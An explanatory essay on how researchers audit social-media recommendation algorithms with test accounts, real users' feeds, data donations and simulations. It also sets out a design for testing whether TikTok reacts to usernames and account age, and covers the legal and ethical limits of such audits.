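Each day, their browser extension opened five videos about the 2020 American election, one after another. It played each for two minutes and then followed YouTube's next suggestion five times. For the first three days it started from videos that supported false claims of election fraud, for the next three from neutral videos, and for the last three from videos that opposed the claims. After each three-day stage, the extension deleted the history it had created. It also followed chains from the same starting videos in a private window, where YouTube had no personal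 history to use.

The volunteers' histories changed which videos YouTube recommended but did not significantly change how much misinformation the chains contained (p = 0.53). This is mildly reassuring for audits that use accounts with little history, but it doesn't prove that history had no effect on misinformation. The starting video may have largely determined what followed.

The size of an effect matters as well as its direction. Chains that started from videos supporting the fraud claims contained more misinformation than the others, which fits a filter bubble. But in those chains, a supporting video led directly to another only about 2% of the time for Democrats, 4% for Republicans and 8% for independents. In chains that started from videos opposing the claims, one opposing video led to another about half the time in all three groups, so any bubble was much stronger around those videos.

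This design addresses only part of the platforms' objection. The account histories were real, but the extension chose the videos and played them in a background window, so the volunteers couldn't abandon a video that bored or annoyed them. The volunteers also weren't a random sample, and 99 of the 400 people who qualified took part. Clément Henin, a researcher interviewed by AlgorithmWatch, expects browser plug-ins to attract mainly people who are already enthusiastic about auditing.

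### What real users' feeds show

Feeds from real users can confirm a pattern found with sock puppets. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* analyses the Twitter feeds of 806 Americans in February 2023, comparing each person's algorithmic feed with their chronological feed at the same moment. Right-leaning accounts were more visible in the algorithmic feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. This fits the 2024 audit in which test accounts that followed nobody received right-leaning timelines, although the two studies took place more than a year apart and measured different things.

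The real feeds also suggest that Twitter's algorithm may have favoured right-leaning accounts for reasons other than their politics. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, Elon Musk's posts appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. Accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted gained visibility, as did accounts that posted more agitating content. Once the researchers controlled for Musk's replies and retweets and for the accounts' posting style and verification, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared.

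A platform can also randomly assign real users to different versions of a feed. Twitter did this with about two million people and reported in 2021 that its algorithm favoured right-wing parties in six of the seven countries it studied. Such experiments combine real behaviour with a control group, but *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* notes that they are rare and happen only if the platform chooses to run them.

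European data-protection law entitles TikTok users to request their own records, and outside researchers can ask them to donate these. According to *AutoLike* (2025), a paper on automated auditing, Zannettou and colleagues used donations from 347 users to measure how much of each video people watched and how often they liked one. Mosnar and colleagues summarise the study as finding that people left most videos unfinished and liked recommended videos more often as time passed. A script that watches every video to the end and never changes its habits therefore imitates an ordinary user poorly.

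Donors may not be typical, either. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) asked 1,590 people who had completed a survey about TikTok to donate their data. Only 430 signed up, and 203 never came back, most likely because of privacy concerns. That left 227 people, or 14% of those invited. The donated feeds will look worse than typical ones if people who worry about their TikTok use are more willing to donate, or better if people hide embarrassing or distressing viewing by not donating.

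Surveys avoid some of these losses but rely on users to recognise what they have seen. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* asked adolescents about harmful videos on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai. Few said they had never seen any, yet a large proportion said the content they saw "rarely" or "never" made them uncomfortable. The study concludes that many adolescents fail to recognise harmful content. But they may instead recognise it and not be bothered by it, and we can't tell which from their answers.

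Real-user data might also reveal differences by age. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers for 29 American states suing Meta showed a jury internal company documents in August 2026. The lawyers argue that the documents indicate teenagers on Instagram were more likely than adults to see harmful content. If the states are right, the documents show how common this exposure was among real people, which small sock-puppet audits can't measure. But like any comparison of real users, they wouldn't isolate the effect of registered age.

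### Why blind followers end up in niches

Several audits have found that bots that blindly follow YouTube's recommendations are led to increasingly extreme videos. But studies of real viewing records have found that people mostly reach extreme videos by other routes, such as subscriptions and links from other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show how both findings could be true.

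The simulated platform has 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The 200 centre videos have broad appeal, while the 75 far-left and 75 far-right videos appeal strongly to a few users. The recommender finds the ten people whose viewing histories are most similar to the user's and favours the videos those ten have watched. It then offers 20 videos, and the user picks one.

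In the first simulation, new users picked videos at random, as a bot might. Wherever they started, the recommender offered them more and more far-left and far-right videos. The far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 rounds for those who started with one far-right video. In the second simulation, users picked according to their own tastes. Those who started in the centre were rarely offered far-left or far-right videos and rarely chose them.

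The drift probably happens because fans of a niche have watched many of the same videos. Suppose each far-right fan has watched 40 of the 75 far-right videos, and each centrist has watched 40 of the 200 centrist ones. On average, 53% of the fans will have watched a given far-right video, but only 20% of the centrists will have watched a given centrist one. Once a bot has picked a few far-right videos at random, some of the users most similar to it are far-right fans, so the recommender gives high scores to the videos many of those fans have watched. A real centrist would ignore those videos, so the recommender would be less likely to offer more of them.

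Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also use the simulation to define amplification, by comparing what users watch with what they would have chosen from the whole catalogue according to their tastes. If left-wing videos would have made up 25% of a user's choices but make up 50% of what that user watches, the recommender has amplified them. By this measure, the recommender never amplified far-left or far-right topics on average, even for users who liked them. This agrees with *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, in which users with partisan tastes watched more partisan videos than bots that followed YouTube's suggestions.

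Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tried only one set of parameters and describe their model as something like an existence proof. It shows that the paradox can have this explanation, but not that YouTube works this way. The simulated users also have fixed tastes, so the model can't show whether recommendations gradually change what people want. The model doesn't depend on politics, since a harmless niche such as Japanese carpentry could produce the same drift.

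The argument applies to some of the age and username audits better than others. Eltaher and colleagues' accounts watched every video for about 20 seconds, much like the users who picked at random. A real 13-year-old who disliked the harmful videos would skip them and might soon see fewer, while one who found them fascinating might see more. The "loseweight" accounts were closer to devoted fans, because they liked every video on a few subjects and skipped the rest. The main doubt about these accounts is how many real teenagers behave this way.

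### When companies run the test accounts

In 2019 Facebook's own researchers created three test accounts, posing as an Indian user, a conservative American called "Carol Smith" and a liberal American called "Karen Jones". According to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, all three engaged only with content that Facebook recommended. Within days the liberal account was seeing memes that mocked the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, and Facebook guided the conservative one towards the QAnon conspiracy theory.

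The conservative account had started with a few mainstream or verified pages, such as those of Fox News and Donald Trump. VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* reports that its page recommendations had turned towards polarising content within a day. (The two American accounts had different names but also different interests, so they can't show whether the names mattered.)

The Indian account ran for three weeks in February 2019 and followed only pages and groups that Facebook recommended. *Facebook has struggled to curb divisive content in India* (Saaliq and Pathi, 2021) describes how the account's feed filled with nationalist messages, misinformation and graphic violence. An attack in Kashmir had just killed more than 40 Indian soldiers and brought the country close to war with Pakistan. Facebook's researcher acknowledged that these weeks weren't typical, but argued that they showed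 what could happen during a crisis.

Employees ran similar tests with material aimed at young or unhappy users. CBS News' *Facebook knew Instagram was pushing girls to dangerous content* reports that in 2021 someone at Instagram posed as a 13-year-old girl looking for diet tips, and the app recommended accounts with names such as "skinny binge". At TikTok, an employee followed several accounts devoted to sadness and pain and reported falling into a "negative" filter bubble after 20 minutes. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024), in *States probed TikTok for years*, found the employee's description in a lawsuit whose redactions had failed. TikTok replied that the lawsuit quoted selectively and took outdated documents out of context.

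After these tests, the companies can't easily argue that test accounts reveal nothing useful. Facebook told CBS News that the conservative account was "a perfect example" of research that improves its systems, and that it helped inform the decision to remove QAnon. The company also said the Indian test had prompted more rigorous analysis and product changes.

But the internal tests have the same weaknesses as many outside audits. Each relied on one account, apparently with no matched account for comparison, and an employee chose what it would follow. The tests can show that a certain kind of feed occurs, but they are also open to the objection that test accounts can't measure typical experience. Unlike outside auditors, a company can check its own records. If it thinks an audit exaggerates, it could publish the share of real teenagers whose feeds resemble the test account's.

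### Rerunning the TikTok audits

Even a finding that holds for real users may not last. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues reran parts of two TikTok audits. One, by Boeker and Urman, was more than three and a half years old, and the other, by Vombatkere and colleagues, was more recent. In most tests, they ran two new accounts side by side that differed in one respect, such as location, how long they watched certain videos, or whether they liked videos or followed creators.

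| Question | Earlier audits | 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Which action changes the feed most? | Following creators | Watching videos for longer |
| Does watching more than 75% of a video make much difference? | No | Yes, especially if the account watches it four times |
| How similar are the feeds of identical accounts? | 35% | 10% |
| How much of the feed matches the account's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |

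The last result is roughly the same, but the first three are not. TikTok may now give more weight to viewing time and less to follows, or it may not have counted the likes and follows made through its website. Those were missing from most of the accounts' records, although likes and follows made in the mobile app did appear. If TikTok didn't count the website ones, the rerun couldn't test whether following still matters.

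The result for viewing time avoids this problem, but it isn't strong. When accounts watched selected videos for longer, the similarity between their feeds and the control accounts' feeds fell by only one or two percentage points during the test, and most tests used a single pair of accounts. The earlier audits may have underestimated the effect of viewing time, since bots in some of them watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than other videos.

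The drop in similarity from 35% to 10% suggests that twin accounts now have less in common, which matters for username tests. The rerun measured similarity by hashtags, so the decline is meaningful only if the earlier audit used a comparable measure. Similarity between other identical accounts in the rerun ranged from 2% to 28%.

Repeating the audits took nine person-months. One team's code was no longer available, and the other's was incomplete. The original bots had looked for videos about a sports event that was long over. By then, TikTok was also showing more livestreams (about one in 20 videos) and more advertisements (about one in four). Because the earlier teams hadn't released the videos their bots received, Mosnar and colleagues couldn't tell whether TikTok had changed its algorithm or its users had posted different things.

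Findings can fail to reproduce within months. In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that TikTok led bots into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, and that one bot received a stream of depressing content in under half an hour. According to AlgorithmWatch, Finnish researchers had repeated the experiment by December and found no such effect. Either a change at TikTok or a difference in method could explain this.

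Other problems persist. Juneja and colleagues describe a 2021 repeat of the 2019 YouTube misinformation audit by Hussein's team. YouTube had changed its policies between the two audits, but the second found no overall improvement, and recommendations on some subjects had become worse.

### Recognition and publicity

A platform may detect some test accounts and show them a different feed without the researchers knowing. This matters most in a username test, because the name itself could make one group of accounts look more suspicious than the other. A platform might classify "nora_5518" as more likely to be a bot than "knitting_nora" because of the number. The two accounts could then receive different feeds even if the recommender ignored the word "knitting". The name would have caused the difference, but the same effect might not occur for a real person with that username, because their behaviour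 would quickly look human.

Companies can also change a system after an audit attracts attention, and the change might fix only the reported example rather than protect users more broadly. After 2022, TikTok could have stopped its system from reacting to "loseweight" without changing how it treats other names, though there is no evidence that it did. If someone repeated the experiment now with the same name and found no difference, they couldn't tell whether TikTok had changed its system or the original result had been due to chance.

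## How would one test a username or account-age effect properly?

To test a username effect properly, researchers would assign names at random to a few hundred accounts, record what the platform recommends before the accounts do anything, and only then have them behave like users. Account age needs a separate experiment, with accounts that researchers open and leave unused for months. Nobody appears to have published either test. On TikTok, where the "loseweight" experiment took place, the first would take about 256 accounts and the second another 128.

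### One prediction, written down first

Before opening any accounts, the researchers publish a prediction and the analysis that will test it. They might predict that fitness videos will make up a larger share of the first 50 recommendations for accounts with fitness usernames than for accounts with cooking usernames. They also state how they will label videos and what they will do if TikTok bans some accounts. They treat every other comparison as secondary, because the design allows dozens and a few would look significant by chance.

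Fitness and cooking suit a first test because both subjects are harmless and easy to recognise. If TikTok infers interests from usernames in general, a test with these names should detect it. A negative result wouldn't rule out an effect from "loseweight", since a safety filter might react only to names about weight loss. The researchers could then repeat the test with such names.

### Sixteen words for each subject

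The "loseweight" experiment used a single phrase, so even a clear result might have applied only to that phrase. A better test uses three lists of 16 words each: fitness words such as "barbell", cooking words such as "casserole", and neutral words such as "tuesday".

Suppose TikTok reacts only to the word "gym" and shows accounts with that word 8 percentage points more fitness videos. An audit that used only "gym" would report an 8-point effect of fitness names, and one that used only "barbell" would report none. With 16 words the average effect is half a point, which is a fairer description of fitness names in general. (An audit of this size would probably miss it.)

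The test includes cooking names because TikTok might take a neutral name such as "greta_5518" for a bot's. Fitness and cooking names look equally human, so bot detection based on the name can't explain a difference between their results. The neutral names then help to show whether fitness names increase the number of fitness videos or cooking names reduce it.

The accounts run in 32 sets of eight. All eight accounts in a set use the same first name as their display name, and each set has a different one, so names within a set differ only in the username. The Greta set includes two accounts from each word list, one with a registered age of 16 and the other 30. The other two accounts are controls. All eight start at the same time on phones of the same model. A random draw determines which phone each account uses and which age is paired with each word.

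| Arm | Registered age 16 | Registered age 30 | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness names | 32 | 32 | Share of fitness videos, against cooking names |
| Cooking names | 32 | 32 | Share of cooking videos, against fitness names |
| Neutral names | 32 | 32 | Both shares, against the fitness and cooking names |
| Twins of neutral accounts | 16 | 16 | Difference within each pair of twins, to measure chance |
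| Positive control | 16 | 16 | Share of fitness videos, against neutral names |

Each name list has 64 accounts, just enough to detect a gap of half a standard deviation with 80% power. The comparison between registered ages has 96 accounts on each side and can detect a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Testing whether a fitness name matters more at 16 than at 30 is much harder because each cell has only 32 accounts. The two name effects would have to differ by about one standard deviation for the test to detect it.

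A team that can't afford 256 phones will have to reuse them, which risks carry-over. Assigning accounts to phones at random in every round would at least stop the carry-over from consistently favouring one arm.

### Three phases

In the first phase, software only records what each account is shown. Five times in a day, it requests ten recommendations and ends the session before any video plays. If 5% of the videos shown to new accounts are about fitness, the share in a sample of 50 has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points from sampling alone. The smallest gap the test could reliably detect is then about 1.5 points, such as 5% against 6.5%. That gap would be larger if accounts also differed for other reasons.

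*Empire Amplifier* began with a test of this kind on YouTube. The researchers opened the homepage in 464 fresh browsers, half in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, and half in a village where people rarely speak Russian, and recorded the top six recommendations. The share of Russian-language videos did not differ significantly between the two places. The puppets had no usernames, but the same comparison would work for accounts that have them.

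In the second phase, each account is shown 200 videos. It finishes every fifth one and leaves the others after two seconds, whatever they are about. Suppose fitness makes up 6% of the feed for "greta_barbell" and 4% for "greta_casserole". Each account finishes a fifth of its fitness videos and a fifth of everything else, so neither shows a preference for fitness. If the recommender compares these rates, any initial effect of the name should gradually fade. If it only counts finished videos, the gap may persist, because "greta_barbell" has finished more fitness videos.

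A script that ignores content can still change a feed. Mosnar and colleagues set some TikTok accounts to like videos or follow creators at random. The average play count of videos shown to these accounts fell by 67% during the test, compared with 18% for their controls. But among accounts that watched random videos for longer, it fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for controls. With so few accounts, both contrasts may be due to chance. If every arm runs the same position-based script, researchers don't have to assume that random actions have no effect.

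The third phase uses a more realistic script for another 200 videos. The accounts now respond to content, by the same rules in every arm, so a small difference between feeds can grow.

| Where the fitness and cooking names differ | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In the first phase, then fading | The name informs TikTok's first guess, and viewing data replaces it |
| In the first phase, then steady | TikTok keeps using the name, or the early difference sustains itself |
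| From the second phase onwards | TikTok interprets the same actions differently depending on the name, or reacts to the name only after a delay |
| Only in the third phase | The script has amplified a difference too small to detect earlier, or the name matters only alongside certain behaviour |
| In no phase, although the positive control works | Any average effect is probably smaller than about half a standard deviation |

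The same reasoning applies to registered age, except that a steady difference is more likely to come from a rule, since TikTok openly limits what minors see. For either trait, researchers should compare arms within the same phase. Comparing the first phase with the third would mix the script's effect with the effects of time, a longer history and newly posted videos.

### Checking that the test works

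A positive control checks whether the test can detect a difference between feeds by including a change that should affect them. Here, the positive-control accounts choose fitness when TikTok asks new users about their interests, while all the others skip the question. In the second phase, they also finish every fitness video. If they still receive no more fitness videos than the neutral accounts, a finding of no effect for usernames means little.

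The positive control has to be something that reliably changes feeds. In *Empire Amplifier*, puppets that watched ten Kyrgyz-language cartoons were not then shown mostly Kyrgyz videos, and they probably saw fewer of them than brand-new users did. The same kind of training worked for Russian cartoons and for adult videos in either language. A team that used the Kyrgyz cartoons as its positive control would have wrongly concluded that its equipment was broken.

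The twin control for "greta_tuesday" might be called "greta_tuesdays". If twins' recommendations differ much less than those of other pairs of neutral accounts, the words chosen as neutral may be affecting the recommendations.

Coders then label the videos without knowing which accounts received them. In *Empire Amplifier*, the puppets recorded 26,016 recommendations, which included 10,741 different videos. Two students labelled the languages in each video, and a third broke ties, at about two videos a minute and $0.09 per label. The 256 TikTok accounts would record 115,200 recommendations. If the same proportion were unique, having two coders label each video would take about 800 hours and cost roughly $8,600.

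For the main analysis, the researchers calculate one share for each account and compare the accounts with fitness names to those with cooking names within each set. They then shuffle the names within each set thousands of times and count how often the shuffled names give a gap at least as large as the real one. Because each word appears in four account names, they should also check that the result doesn't depend on one or two words.

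The team should also report how many accounts each arm lost. If TikTok banned more fitness accounts than cooking accounts, the remaining accounts might no longer be comparable. Of the 15 accounts that TikTok banned after Mosnar and colleagues' audit, most had only watched videos, without liking or following anything. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit. Finally, the team should request each account's data from TikTok, as Mosnar and colleagues did, to check that the platform recorded what the script did.

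### Waiting six months

Every account in the tenure experiment has a neutral name and a registered age of 30. The researchers open 32 accounts in January, leave them unused, and test them in July alongside 32 new ones. They open another 32 in April, leave them unused, and test them in October alongside 32 new ones. In total, the experiment compares 64 idle accounts with 64 new ones.

The second round helps separate tenure from sign-up date. If the older accounts differ from the new ones in the same way in both rounds, tenure becomes the more likely explanation.

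Each account then goes through the first two phases, which show whether account age matters for empty accounts, for accounts with a history, or for both. The popularity of the recommended videos would be a sensible main measure, since new TikTok accounts seem to start with more popular videos. The team should open spare accounts, because TikTok may ban some during the wait. Six months is arbitrary, and the experiment would miss a rule that takes effect after a year.

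### A language model as the script

The third phase needs a script that behaves like a person but follows the same rules in every arm. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, the audit of X around the 2024 US election, used a language model to make the decisions.

The researchers drew the age, gender, race, city and education of the audit's 14 personas at random, in proportions based on the American census. They took the personas' political views from nine types defined by the Pew Research Center, such as "Populist Right" and "Outsider Left". They wrote each persona into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o and sent the model one post at a time. The model could like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

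Every account with the same persona had the same prompt, even when the researchers changed its birth date, location or display name. If they replaced a woman's name with a man's, the model still acted as a woman. They then calculated, for each persona,

effect of the change = average for the changed accounts − average for the unchanged accounts.

If GPT-4o likes too many posts of some kind, it should do so in both groups, so a constant bias cancels out. But as with any script that responds to content, the comparison still combines the effect of the trait with the model's reactions to it. The first two phases of the TikTok test would help separate these.

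The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, with four ten-minute sessions a day in X's recommended feed and four in its chronological one. The researchers planned 1,120 accounts, but 294 failed verification at sign-up, so 826 ran. With about 15 accounts in each group instead of 20, a comparison within one persona can reliably detect only gaps of about one standard deviation or more. Sign-up succeeded for 68% of planned accounts in the group with changed locations and 78% in the unchanged group, the lowest and highest rates. The researchers argue that these failures can't bias the results because accounts within a group are interchangeable. This is reasonable as long as whatever blocked some accounts didn't also affect the feeds of the rest.

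The paper doesn't report what the audit cost. GPT-4o made about 243,000 decisions, each in a separate request. If each request cost one cent, which is a guess, the total would have been about $2,400. Creating and maintaining the accounts may well have cost more.

The audit's clearest results are about differences between the two feeds, not the effects of birth dates or display names. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed, and their share was 39% higher in the recommended feed. The share of right-leaning posts was also 23% higher there, while the share of left-leaning posts didn't change significantly. The increase in toxic posts was 80% for left-leaning personas, with no significant increase for right-leaning ones. These figures compare whole feeds, so they include the effects of both ranking and adding posts from strangers.

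The results also changed as the accounts aged. On an account's first day, the share of left-leaning posts was 22% lower in the recommended feed than in the chronological one. Over the full first week it was only 6% lower, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. A one-day audit would have reached a different conclusion. The design can't show whether the change came from the accounts' age, their growing history or the news after the election.

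The puppets were less lifelike than one would expect from the method. The researchers told GPT-4o to react to at least one post in five, but it reacted to 63%, mostly by opening the replies. It liked 6% of posts and followed only 13 authors during the experiment. It judged each post with no record of the previous ones, so seeing many posts on a subject could not make it less likely to react to the next. Each account stayed on a post for as long as GPT-4o took to answer, which would be a serious problem on TikTok, where viewing time is a strong signal.

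The main measure, the gap between the two feeds, may also miss part of an effect. Each account chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. If X suggested different people to older users, a birth date could change both feeds, and the gap would show only some of the difference. A username test should therefore also analyse the recommended feed on its own. The model must never see the account's username, because a name like "greta_barbell" might change how it acts.

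### Terms of service and the law

Running automated accounts may break a platform's terms of service, as Mosnar and colleagues acknowledge. Platforms can ban such accounts whatever the law says.

In the United States, researchers have also worried about prosecution. The audit of X cites Sandvig v. Barr as having allowed researchers to violate terms of service, and its team worked with a law clinic to check its approach. Christian Sandvig, lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, was one of the researchers who brought the case. But the case was about criminal liability under the federal computer-misuse law. It doesn't oblige a platform to tolerate false accounts or rule out a civil suit for breach of contract.

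In the EU, Mosnar and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act permits researchers to breach platform terms when they study systemic risks, such as the spread of harmful content. Their interpretation may not cover every audit. In a talk summarised by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the social scientist Katrin Weller explained that Article 40(12) concerns access to public data and that platforms disagree about what counts as public. A feed that only one account can see might not qualify. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor its detailed implementing rules define "data", which lets platforms interpret the word narrowly.

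Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data. They could ask TikTok whether its recommender uses the viewer's username, birth date or account creation date, and request the results of any internal experiments on these. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, study a systemic risk, meet data-security standards and apply separately for each platform, but they needn't be based in the EU. National regulators review the applications, and Ireland's handles most of the large platforms. According to Bruns, the regulators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026.

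Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that regulators can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. But researchers have lost access to data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, a year later. She asks who will be able to check independently whether new protections for teenagers work, such as the default time limits Meta agreed to in August 2026, subject to court approval. A registered-age experiment could partly check this without Meta's data.

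### Other users and the people who watch

Test accounts can affect people who never agreed to take part. If 100 of them like a video that had 50 likes, they triple its count and may lead the platform to recommend it more widely. Mosnar and colleagues limited this by using few accounts, focusing on popular videos and afterwards undoing the accounts' actions where they could. The accounts in the audit of X never posted anything, and its researchers say that letting them post would require much closer ethical oversight. In the TikTok test, the accounts wouldn't like or follow anything until the third phase.

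Strangers may also contact accounts that appear to belong to teenagers, as the anorexia "coach" did in the Tech Transparency Project's Instagram test. The team should decide beforehand who reads such messages and when to report them to the platform or the police.

Staff face a different risk if the researchers repeat the test with weight-loss names. If 2% of the unique videos were about self-harm, coders would have to judge about 950 such videos, with two people viewing each one. Software could filter out the obviously harmless videos first, and coders could work from muted clips or transcripts, in short shifts, with the right to stop at any time. The team can hide which account received each video and still tell coders, before they agree to the work, what they are likely to see.
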